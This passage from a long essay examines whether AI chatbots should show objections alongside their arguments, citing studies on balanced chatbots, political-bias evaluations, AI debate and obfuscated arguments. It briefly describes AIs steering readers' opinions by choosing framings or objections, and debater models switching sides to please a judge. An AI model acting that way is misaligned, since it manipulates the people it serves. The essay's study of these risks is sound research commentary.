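- The first pick was wrong (probability 2/3) and the host happened to miss the car (probability 1/2), which comes to 1/3.

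The two are equally likely, so switching wins half the time. An explanation that omits what the host knows therefore has a gap, and "This depends on the host knowing where the car is" would be an excellent objection to it, because it points the reader to the missing premise that the answer depends on.

So the harm comes from requiring an objection when no good one is left. If the explanation states the host's rule, an honest search should find no good objection, but a system that must always produce one will argue that the odds are fifty-fifty. The system should be free to report that it found none.

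The argument over universal objections tends to treat searching for an objection and showing it as one decision, but a system can search every time and show only objections that are strong enough. The search may find flaws that a quick risk check would overlook. This approach requires judging how strong each objection is, which models aren't good at yet. But in Drucker and Mahowald's experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 erred by accepting too many counterexamples, so a system with the same leniency would mostly err by showing weak objections that a universal rule would show anyway.

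The system can keep the objections it doesn't show one click away and on file for auditors. This recovers much of the auditability of always showing objections, but not the simplicity.

### Balanced chatbots earn trust

Two recent studies examined how people feel about chatbots that present both sides. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of a chatbot called Infobot, led by Shreya Dubey of the University of Amsterdam. Infobot offered eight headlines about climate change. Four reflected mainstream science, and the other four included arguments against climate action and stories calling climate change a hoax. Participants read summaries of at least four articles and then rated the chatbot.

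In the first study, the researchers divided 177 American adults by how strongly they believed in conspiracy theories in general. The strong believers trusted Infobot more than the others did and were more willing to use something like it again. But the two groups hardly differed in what they believed about global warming, so the researchers ran a second study with 58 people, divided them by their beliefs about climate conspiracies, and found the same result.

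It is unclear whether a chatbot that puts the hoax story next to the science helps people who think the news is rigged, though it is easy to see why they would like it. In the first study, both groups opened similar numbers of mainstream and alternative articles, but the strong believers spent less time reading the mainstream ones. Dubey herself warned that the feature that made the chatbot appealing could "end up legitimising misinformation". The studies also can't show that balance earned the chatbot users' trust, because nobody used a one-sided Infobot.

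Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, compared versions of a chatbot built on GPT-3.5. Their 83 participants discussed with it whether economic growth can help protect the environment. The balanced version gave an argument for and an argument against whatever the participant had claimed. The opposing version always disagreed, and the reinforcing version always agreed.

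| | Changed their stance | Trust in the chatbot (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced (29 people) | 31% | 5.49 |
| Opposing (27 people) | 59% | 4.56 |
| Reinforcing (27 people) | 33% | 5.17 |

People trusted the balanced chatbot most and the opposing one least, but the opposing one got nearly twice as many people to reconsider. A developer who chose between them by trust ratings would drop the opposing one.

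The bottom row shows that a third of the people whose chatbot agreed with everything also changed their stance. Some of this is probably ordinary fluctuation, since going from "I agree" to "I'm not sure" counted as a change. The balanced chatbot did no better, so putting arguments for and against side by side may have had little effect on people's stances.

The evidence for the opposing chatbot's lead is also weak. Its difference from the balanced version was significant (p < 0.05) but wouldn't be after correcting for three comparisons, and its difference from the reinforcing version just missed significance. The question has no right answer, so nobody can say whether the people who changed their minds ended up with better views.

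When participants came to agree with the opposing chatbot, it switched sides to keep disagreeing, and some noticed. One called it unreliable because "it changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once." An objection to a fixed argument doesn't have this problem. Song and colleagues suggest giving each viewpoint its own chatbot, which is another reason to present the objector as a separate voice.

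### What Anthropic and OpenAI do

The two companies' published rules fall between always showing an objection and sometimes showing one. Anthropic instructs Claude Opus 4.6 to end persuasive content with the other side, which is close to a universal rule for one kind of request. For political topics, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists a more selective ideal, that Claude should try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus.

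A request can be for persuasive content even when the question is settled, as with the Monty Hall problem. Mathematicians agree about it, so a person who asks Claude for the answer should get the answer. But if someone asks for a *persuasive essay* in favour of switching, the instruction for Opus 4.6, read literally, calls for the other side. Presumably Claude usually handles this sensibly, by mentioning that switching doesn't help if the host doesn't know where the car is.

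In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI wanted the model to explain the best-supported arguments for each significant view on questions with several perspectives. The model was to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidence. A model following this rule would almost never give opposing views equal space. It would also give little space to good objections that few people hold, as is often true of good objections in philosophy when they are new.

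Anthropic also tests its models' behavior with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics. The two prompts in each pair come from opposite sides, and the tasks range from persuasive essays to funny stories. A Claude model grades whether both sides got equally good help, whether the answers acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused.

In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. (Anthropic first published 28% for Sonnet and corrected it eleven days later.) Even Opus, which scored highest, left out opposing views more than half the time with its usual system prompt. Some of those answers were funny stories, which are arguably better without a counterargument.

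Later figures are mostly about the first measure, even-handedness:

| Date | Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% |
| April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1, no system prompt | 98.3% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 99% |

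The April figures come from Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). The September figure comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The Stochastic Parrot reports the October score from an Anthropic post on the US midterms. Anthropic has updated the evaluation over this period, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

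These scores are high, but they don't measure whether each reader sees the opposing side. A model that wrote equally good, completely one-sided essays for the left and the right would deserve full marks for even-handedness, even though someone who asked for only one essay would read only one side.

The measure for opposing views matters more here. In September 2026, the newest finding on it was that Fable 5.1 was the most likely of Anthropic's recent models to acknowledge opposing views on claude.ai, the company's consumer site. Even this measure is easy to satisfy, because the grader looks for qualifications and caveats, such as sentences with "however" or "although", as well as plain statements of the other side. "However, some people disagree" would presumably get some credit, even though it doesn't identify a premise.

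Graders can also apply different standards of balance. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the grader. In some pairs of answers, one answer only noted that the issue was complex and that people differ, without doing the task in the prompt. Claude marked such pairs down, but GPT-5 sometimes passed them as even-handed.

A rule limited to politics would also exclude most of what people discuss with chatbots. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 5.75% of American conversations on claude.ai touch on politics, public policy or social issues. The argument that parents owe nothing extra to their own children might not count as any of these.

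### Getting the reader to do some work

An objection doesn't help a reader who skims it. Tomaino (2026) found that people argue back less against AI, so they may be especially passive with it. If so, designers shouldn't rely on readers to think of the objections they would have raised against a human opponent.

In the classic study of how to make people think about the other side, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies to read, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People normally think the study that agrees with them was better conducted, and their views become more extreme after reading both. Asking participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible made no real difference. The bias largely disappeared in a third group, who had to ask themselves at each step whether they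 would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

The general request probably failed because people already think they are being fair. The specific one gave them something to do. A chatbot could borrow it almost word for word: "Would this step convince you if it led to a conclusion you disliked?" That question suits readers who are inclined to accept an argument because they like its conclusion. It does less for a reader who has no stake in the conclusion and has simply missed a false premise. Imagining the opposite result won't reveal the premise, so that reader needs to see the objection itself.

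Asking readers to write one objection of their own is probably reasonable, but asking for ten would be a mistake. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker reported in 2002 that people who had to list many ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that its outcome had been inevitable, apparently because they took the difficulty of the task as a sign that there were few alternatives. A reader who struggles to find a fifth objection to a bad argument may similarly conclude that the argument is good.

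A small task tied to the objection on the screen seems more promising. The system could ask the reader which premise the objection denies. For "Two doors remain, so it's fifty-fifty", the reader has to go back to the argument to find that the denied premise must be that the first pick keeps its one-in-three chance. The only reason the objection gives for denying this is the number of doors. The objection that kinship involves a commitment denies the premise that kinship is just another kind of distance, and it supplies a reason. Answering the question therefore makes the bad objection look weaker and the good one stronger. No reported experiment has tested this task.

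Written justification demands more of readers, and its effect depends on who has to provide it. If the system asks for a reason only when readers accept the AI's suggestion, which is the natural design when the worry is over-reliance, tired readers will reject suggestions to avoid writing. This will look like a success in any test that contains only unsound arguments. Asking for a sentence whether readers accept or reject avoids biasing the choice.

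The most demanding option is to have the reader debate the AI. Arguing against one's own view is an extended form of "consider the opposite", and it forces a person to find out how good the other case is. But people who argue for an assigned position tend to move towards it, whether or not it is right. Arguing *for* one's own view gives practice in answering objections but may mainly harden the view. A chatbot shouldn't impose either exercise without warning on someone who asked a quick question.

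In many experiments, people commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice, which probably makes them more careful. A system that asks for a first opinion should likewise do so before showing the argument. Asking between the argument and the objection could lead readers to defend the opinion they just gave, a danger the homeopathy experiments pointed to.

Requiring effort also drives people away. In BIT's trial, about a third of the participants who had to answer the questioning chatbot never finished. People using a chatbot by choice can leave even more easily, or switch the feature off.

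### A warning instead

A plain warning takes much less work than any of this. In a survey experiment published in February 2026, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison had Americans talk with ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. Some first read a short warning that the chatbot was biased against their party. The warning cut the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%, and people who read it pushed back more during the conversation.

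The warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%, a respectable result for one message meant to defend against a persuasive AI. But ChatGPT was correcting people's mistakes here, so the warning weakened the effect of *good* arguments. The experiment doesn't show how it would have affected bad ones. The warning couldn't help a reader tell good arguments from bad, because it was about the speaker and stayed the same whatever the speaker argued.

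In the debates run by Rahman and colleagues, by contrast, an opponent weakened the wrong side much more than the right one. That difference is a designer's reason for choosing an objection over a warning.

Warnings also vary a good deal in their effects. The AI label tested by Gallegos and colleagues didn't make messages less persuasive. The reminder to verify tested by Bo and colleagues may have helped, but on questions people could check for themselves. When readers can't verify an argument, telling them to do so mostly encourages them to worry.

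### A decision rule

The decision to show an objection should depend on whether the reader can check the claim, how often the AI is wrong about that kind of question, and how bad it would be to accept a wrong conclusion.

Checking comes first because it can make the other two unimportant. A reader who doubts the Monty Hall answer can play thirty rounds with a friend and three playing cards, switching every time, and should win about twenty. Even odds would give about fifteen wins, close enough that thirty rounds could mislead, but another thirty take only a few minutes. This is more useful than any paragraph for or against the answer. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people did about as well with Wikipedia paragraphs as with two opposing explanations, and the paragraphs don't become less useful as models get better at arguing for falsehoods. If a reader can check a claim in minutes,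 the system should offer the check and put the objection behind a link.

Where no check exists, whether to show an objection depends on both the AI's error rate and the stakes. At Design A's acceptance rates, objections do more good than harm when the AI is wrong more than about 17% of the time, assuming that accepting an unsound argument is as bad as rejecting a sound one. If it is three times as bad, the threshold falls to about 6%. In the debates about COVID-19, the threshold when the two errors are equally bad is nearer 30%. These figures are rough guides at best, but they show that high stakes can justify an objection even when the AI is fairly reliable, while an objection to a reliable AI usually isn't justified when the stakes are low.

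| Situation | Can the reader check? | AI's likely error rate | Stakes | What to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the Monty Hall problem | Yes, with three cards | Very low | Low | The argument and the test |
| Correcting a well-studied vaccine myth | Partly, through sources | Low | High if the correction fails | The correction and its sources; an objection only if a strong one exists |
| Choosing a film | Yes, by watching it | Moderate | Very low | The suggestion alone |
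| Advising on an irreversible decision from thin evidence | No | High or unknown | High | The objection every time, and a question about which premise it denies |
| Arguing that parents owe their own children nothing extra | No | Unknown | High for someone who acts on it | The objection every time |

The vaccine row shows that high stakes alone are not a reason to add an objection. If the correction is right, a reader who rejects it may go without the vaccine, so the stakes favor accepting it.

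A developer should apply the rule to kinds of questions and publish the list in advance. Deciding argument by argument would again rely on the selector, with its blind spots, and would again raise the suspicion that the developer is protecting its favourite conclusions. A published list is coarser, and people will dispute it. Someone has to decide that vaccine safety is settled and that the ethics of parenthood isn't, and will sometimes classify a question wrongly. But outsiders can at least see the decision and object to it.

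To keep the error rates accurate, the system could also show objections on a small random share of the exempt questions, perhaps one in fifty, and have experts grade those arguments. If the experts keep finding that the objections are right, the category should lose its exemption. Where experts disagree, grading gives no usable error rate, so the system should show the objection by default.

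## Philosophical arguments, where no answer key exists

Researchers could score readers on vaccine claims and hidden texts because they knew the right answers. Nobody can score readers on whether parents owe their own children more than they owe other people's, because philosophers disagree about it and no experiment or calculation will settle it.

In philosophy, the existence of an objection is also weaker evidence that an argument is unsound, because almost every argument worth discussing faces a respectable one. If 98% of sound arguments and all unsound ones face a respectable objection, learning that one exists multiplies the odds that an argument is unsound by only 1.02. It matters much more whether the argument has a good reply, whether that reply survives a counter-reply, and so on.

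### The chain of replies

The argument about parents treats kinship as just another kind of distance. The exchange over it might go like this:

- Objection: Having a child creates a commitment, and living nearby doesn't.
- Reply: Then a father who never wanted his child owes it nothing special, which few people believe. So the duty can't come from commitment.
- Counter-reply: He did something he knew might produce a child, and people can take on duties by taking risks.
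- Reply: A driver who injures a stranger also took a risk, but owes compensation, not a lifetime of favouritism.
- Counter-reply: Money can compensate a stranger, but a small child needs particular people to bring it up.

Each turn is reasonable, and either side could go on. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, compares philosophy to a debate game with endless time and endless rounds. Dai suggests the number of debate rounds needed to solve a problem as one measure of its difficulty, and expects philosophy to rank as very hard on any such measure.

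A toy model shows why it matters where the exchange stops. Suppose each turn removes the same share, s, of the force of the turn it answers. After one objection, the argument keeps 1 − s of its force. If a reply then weakens the objection, the argument keeps 1 − s(1 − s). If the exchange never stops, the share the argument keeps approaches 1 / (1 + s).

| Force the argument keeps | Each turn knocks out half (s = 0.5) | Each turn knocks out 90% (s = 0.9) |
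|---|---|---|
| After the objection | 50% | 10% |
| After the reply | 75% | 91% |
| After the counter-reply | 63% | 18% |
| After an endless exchange | 67% | 53% |

When the turns are moderately strong, three of them bring the reader within 5 points of the final figure. When each turn almost completely refutes the one before, it takes 22 turns, and until then the reader's verdict depends mostly on which side spoke last. In this model, the argument always looks worse after a single objection than it would after the full exchange, and better after a single reply.

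Another reason to look beyond the objection is that real replies vary in strength. Suppose two arguments each face an objection that removes 90% of their force. One has a reply that removes 90% of the objection's effect, so the argument keeps 91% of its force. The other has a reply that removes only 10%, so it keeps 19%. A reader who sees only the objections can't tell these arguments apart.

A designer could let the exchange run until one side has no good arguments left, but Drucker and Mahowald's experiment showed that models don't reliably detect when that happens. Ending the exchange once the verdict stops changing is better in principle, but the result then depends on the model that gives the verdicts.

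A fixed limit on exchanges is probably the most practical rule. The system could run three exchanges without showing them to the reader, then present an objection that still stands and a sentence about what remains in dispute. For the argument about parents, the sentence might be "This now depends on whether taking a risk can create a duty to care for someone, or only a duty to compensate them." Because the sentence doesn't declare a winner, it matters less which side came last.

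### Whether people can judge philosophy

All of this assumes that readers can judge philosophical objections and replies reasonably well, which Dai doubts. AIs may become very good at persuasion, and Dai thinks people won't know how to defend themselves against bad but persuasive philosophical arguments. Asked why this was worse than economic advice that merely sounds good, Dai answered that bad economic policies can probably be reversed.

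In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai argues that a good long-term future depends on answering many hard philosophical questions correctly. Dai thinks one promising remedy is to understand philosophical reasoning well enough that an AI could distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones. A more optimistic commenter replied that careful people could work on this with an AI's help, and that the AI could hold back risky questions in the meantime. Dai thought the obvious way to use machine learning to speed up philosophy was risky.

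If Dai is right, a paired objection is at best a stopgap. Choosing the best objection requires the ability that Dai says nobody knows how to build, and a reader with weak defences against persuasion would face two persuasive texts instead of one. The pairing could still help a little, because a reader who finds both sides persuasive is less likely to commit to something irreversible.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, sorts research by how people check it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as how well a model predicts text. Ordinary science has experiments, and mathematics has proofs. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue, without ever seeing the answer. Carlsmith thinks human judgment is somewhat informative here and that philosophy has made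 progress, but considers the track record weak because so much disagreement persists.

Philosophy may be the hardest case. Carlsmith points out in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that forecasters can practise on questions that will resolve soon, while moral philosophers never get such feedback. They can find out what other philosophers come to agree on, but that agreement could be mistaken. Some ethical questions may also have no objectively correct answer, in which case people would want an AI to extend their ideas in ways they would endorse on reflection.

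Carlsmith also warns that an AI might be able to predict that a person will give opposite answers to a question depending on how the AI explains it. Such an AI could settle readers' opinions by choosing which objection to show them. Picking the objection by a published standard, such as how much of the argument it refutes, limits that power, though people would still have to check that the AI follows the standard.

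Carlsmith suggests studying how an AI behaves in areas where people can judge its output well, and how far that behaviour carries over to areas where they can't. A designer could do the same with objections by testing them on arguments whose flaws are known.

A more hopeful view comes from a guest essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), argues that people recognise good philosophy better than they produce it. It is easier to see that Derek Parfit, one of the most admired moral philosophers of the last century, was doing excellent work than to do work like it. (Bentham's Bulldog is a philosophy blogger's pen name.)

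The essay uses this as the basis for a plan called the escalating ladder. Philosophers grade AIs on their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions, and developers use the grades to make an AI slightly better than the graders. That AI grades the next one, and so on. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the plan could fail. Recognising good work might stop being easier than producing it, or an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers who never agree. Dickens's worry about training on approval also applies, since each AI is rewarded for whatever impresses its graders.

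If people are better at recognising good philosophy than producing it, that is a reason to pair arguments with objections. A reader who would never have thought of the objection that "kinship involves a commitment" may see its force at once. But recognising good philosophy is different from recognising a sound argument. Plenty of philosophers admire Parfit's work and reject his conclusions. The ability to recognise good philosophy might therefore help a reader dismiss a silly objection, but not help much when the argument and the objection are both good.

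The *AI philosophy competition* may soon provide some evidence of how far leading philosophers agree about which work is good, if the organisers publish each judge's scores separately. The competition, which Forethought funds, asked for AI-produced essays by 31 October 2026, each with a report on how the entrant produced it. The judges include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, and the organisers plan to announce results at the end of January.

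### Flaws that nobody can find

Whoever writes the paired objection has to say which step of the argument fails, and sometimes nobody can. Barnes and Christiano describe such cases, which they call obfuscated arguments, in *Debate update* (2020). Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but the argument is long, only a few steps contain mistakes, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

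They illustrate this with a number called RSA-2048, which is so large that nobody has managed to factor it, although a standard test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has no prime factors at all. One of the claims must be false. But an opponent who could always tell which one would be able to factor the number. (Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to work in a real debate, because the honest side could explain why factoring is so much harder than testing.)

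They found more realistic cases when they had people debate physics problems, such as one about icebergs. They also worked out a general recipe for producing them. The arguer picks a smaller claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The arguer uses this claim to support the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After enough rounds, a false answer rests on many innocent-sounding claims, some of them false, and the arguer doesn't need to know which.

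Suppose an argument has 100 steps and one is wrong. A reader who checks five at random will miss the mistake 95% of the time, and the steps they check will look just as they would in a correct argument. Banning long arguments would not easily solve this, since some true conclusions have no short proof that a layperson could follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may be able to reach an answer in a few steps of its own even when the version a person could check is too long for it to write out.

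A paired objection fails for philosophical arguments, which have no answer key, and it can also do harm. If the system reports that it found no objection, the reader may take that as evidence the argument is sound. If it attacks a step that is fine, the reader checks the step and trusts the argument even more.

Flaws can also be hard to find in short arguments. The ancient Greek philosopher Zeno argued that a fast runner can never overtake a tortoise with a head start, because by the time the runner reaches where the tortoise was, the tortoise has moved on. The conclusion was obviously false, but mathematicians took more than two thousand years to develop the standard account of what is wrong with the argument.

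A sensible reader in ancient Greece would have told Zeno, "I don't know which step fails, but I'm surer that runners overtake tortoises than I am of any of your premises." The system should be able to give this kind of reply, clearly labelled so that the reader doesn't mistake it for an objection to a particular step. It should do so sparingly, because "There must be a mistake somewhere" is just as easy to say about a sound argument for an unwelcome conclusion, and Barnes and Christiano found no general way for a judge to tell the two situations apart.

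### How steady philosophers' judgments are

Philosophers' judgments can depend on things that shouldn't matter, so a panel of philosophers is an imperfect substitute for an answer key. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) asked philosophers and two comparison groups about pairs of moral dilemmas, including versions of the trolley problem. The order of the cases affected all the groups about equally. It also seemed to affect whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect. The doctrine was accepted by 62% of philosophers who judged the switch case first and 46% of those who judged the push case first.

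Schwitzgebel and Cushman followed this up in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), testing 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases as morally equal when the switch case came first, and 56% did when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The specialists' larger shift may be due to chance. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion were swayed no less than the rest.

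Wording mattered even more. When philosophers chose between a safe and a risky response to a disaster, 79% chose the risky one if the question described the outcomes as deaths, compared with 32% if it described them as lives saved.

The researchers told half the participants to consider arguments for and against their first reaction and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the effects of order and wording were no smaller. This is discouraging for any design that relies on readers to think of their own objections. The study didn't show participants any objections, so it isn't direct evidence against doing that.

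A later study, Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found results slightly more favorable to the experts. It tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five kinds of framing. Overall, framing influenced both groups, and the difference between them wasn't significant. But describing the same act as either saving five swimmers or killing one fisherman had a clear effect only on the laypeople.

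Philosophers' opinions still have value despite these results. The 2015 study did not replicate the order effect for the doctrine of double effect, which 59% accepted in one order and 62% in the other. The first case may also teach people something relevant to the second. More importantly, a gut reaction to a trolley case is different from a judgment about whether a conclusion follows. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite work from 1991 in which philosophy graduate students were much better than comparison groups at evaluating arguments and evidence. So it is reasonable to trust a panel more when it says an inference fails than when it says a moral premise is true.

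### AI debates on moral and subjective questions

AI judges would be cheaper than philosophers, but they seem to judge partly by their own opinions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* describes debates between four models on 145 moral dilemmas and contentious questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. The judge picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating.

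When the debaters took turns, speaking second was a clear advantage in five of the six pairings. An objection that comes after the argument may get the same advantage, whether or not the argument is sound. The default of putting the strongest objection last therefore needs testing, by comparing its effect with that of a weak objection in the same position.

The models won more debates when they argued for their stated beliefs. Yet when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's stated view as clearer and more relevant. The two results came from different judges, which may explain the conflict. Ranking objections by how often they win could select different ones than ranking them by quality. The models also tended to switch sides to suit what they had read about the judge, so a model that knows a reader's opinions might choose an objection to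 please that reader.

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on about 900 questions that divide people, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. The models often chose a neutral option when they answered directly and one was available, but they mostly picked a winner when they compared a case for each side. Their verdicts again depended little on which model had made the arguments. A chatbot that sounds balanced in conversation may therefore take sides when judging whether an objection succeeds. Neither experiment used human judges, and most of the models are now old, but both are reasons not to let a single model decide when an exchange is over.

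### A test with planted flaws

A researcher can still test paired objections on philosophy by including arguments whose flaws are known. Three kinds of argument would be useful:

- **Arguments that philosophers agree are flawed.** For example: "People always act on their own desires, so everyone is selfish." The desire may be to help somebody else.
- **Sound arguments, each with a broken copy.** These would provide the main measure.
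- **Contested arguments.** The one about parents belongs here. Researchers would report these results separately and never count a verdict on them as right or wrong.

A familiar case about knowledge can supply one of the sound arguments. A woman glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and concludes that it is two o'clock. She is right, and she has good reason to trust the clock, but she doesn't know the time. So a justified true belief isn't always knowledge. Nearly all philosophers accept this. To plant a flaw, the researcher changes only the conclusion, to "So knowledge doesn't require justification." That doesn't follow, because the case shows only that having a justified true belief isn't enough for knowledge.

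The same system would then write an objection to each version without being told which is which. It should find the faulty last step in the broken copy. Its objection to the original might be that the woman does know the time and was just lucky, which a careful reader can consider and reject.

Before the test begins, several philosophers should read every argument independently and mark any step they think fails. If they disagree about an argument, the researcher should drop it or move it to the contested group. The researcher should also reword well-known examples, so philosophers can't answer from memory, and shuffle the arguments for each reader.

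Each reader would judge twelve arguments: four sound ones, broken copies of four others, two with agreed flaws and two contested ones. At five minutes each, this would take an hour. The researcher would randomly assign each reader to see strong objections, weak ones, neutral text or nothing extra, as in the general design for a fair test. Readers would say whether each argument works, which step fails if it doesn't, and how likely they think the conclusion is.

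Each discernment score would rest on only eight arguments, so the scores would vary a lot, with a standard deviation of perhaps 0.39. By a rough calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point gain in one group over another would require about 105 readers per group, or 420 across the four groups. Detecting a 10-point gain would require about 940 in all. University courses could supply that many students, but philosophers are harder to recruit. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found nearly 500 by emailing departments, but their questionnaire was much shorter. The researcher may have to pay the philosophers or settle for detecting only large effects among them.

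The researcher should decide in advance what would count as success. One reasonable standard is that strong objections raise discernment by at least 10 points over every other condition, while lowering acceptance of sound arguments by no more than 5 points.

| Result | What it would mean for paired objections |
|---|---|
| Strong objections meet the standard, and readers name the faulty step | Clearly in favour |
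| Weak objections work just as well | Against spending effort on finding the strongest objection |
| Readers reject sound and broken arguments equally often | Against, because this is general discounting |
| Readers reject the broken copies but blame the wrong step | Mostly against, because they haven't understood the objection |
| Students improve but philosophers don't | In favour for ordinary readers, but not for helping experts grade AI philosophy |

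A second round could show some readers the argument with only the objection, others a reply as well, and others both a reply and a counter-reply. If adding a fluent reply eliminates the gain from the objection, the designer has a reason to leave replies out. If readers do best with the full exchange, stopping at one objection is a mistake.

The results would probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. A panel can only agree on flaws it can find, so the test would leave out obfuscated arguments and any mistake that philosophers haven't noticed yet. A planted flaw is also a single broken step in an otherwise sound argument, while a bad philosophical argument more often relies on a word whose meaning shifts or a premise that sounds truer than it is.

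Researchers could still use the contested arguments to check whether readers' opinions depend on which side they read last, and whether readers can state both sides in a way that defenders of each would accept. But suppose objections lower acceptance of the argument about parents from 70% to 40%. That is an improvement if the argument is unsound, but if it is sound, the objections have misled nearly a third of the readers. To tell which, researchers would have to know whether parents owe their own children more.
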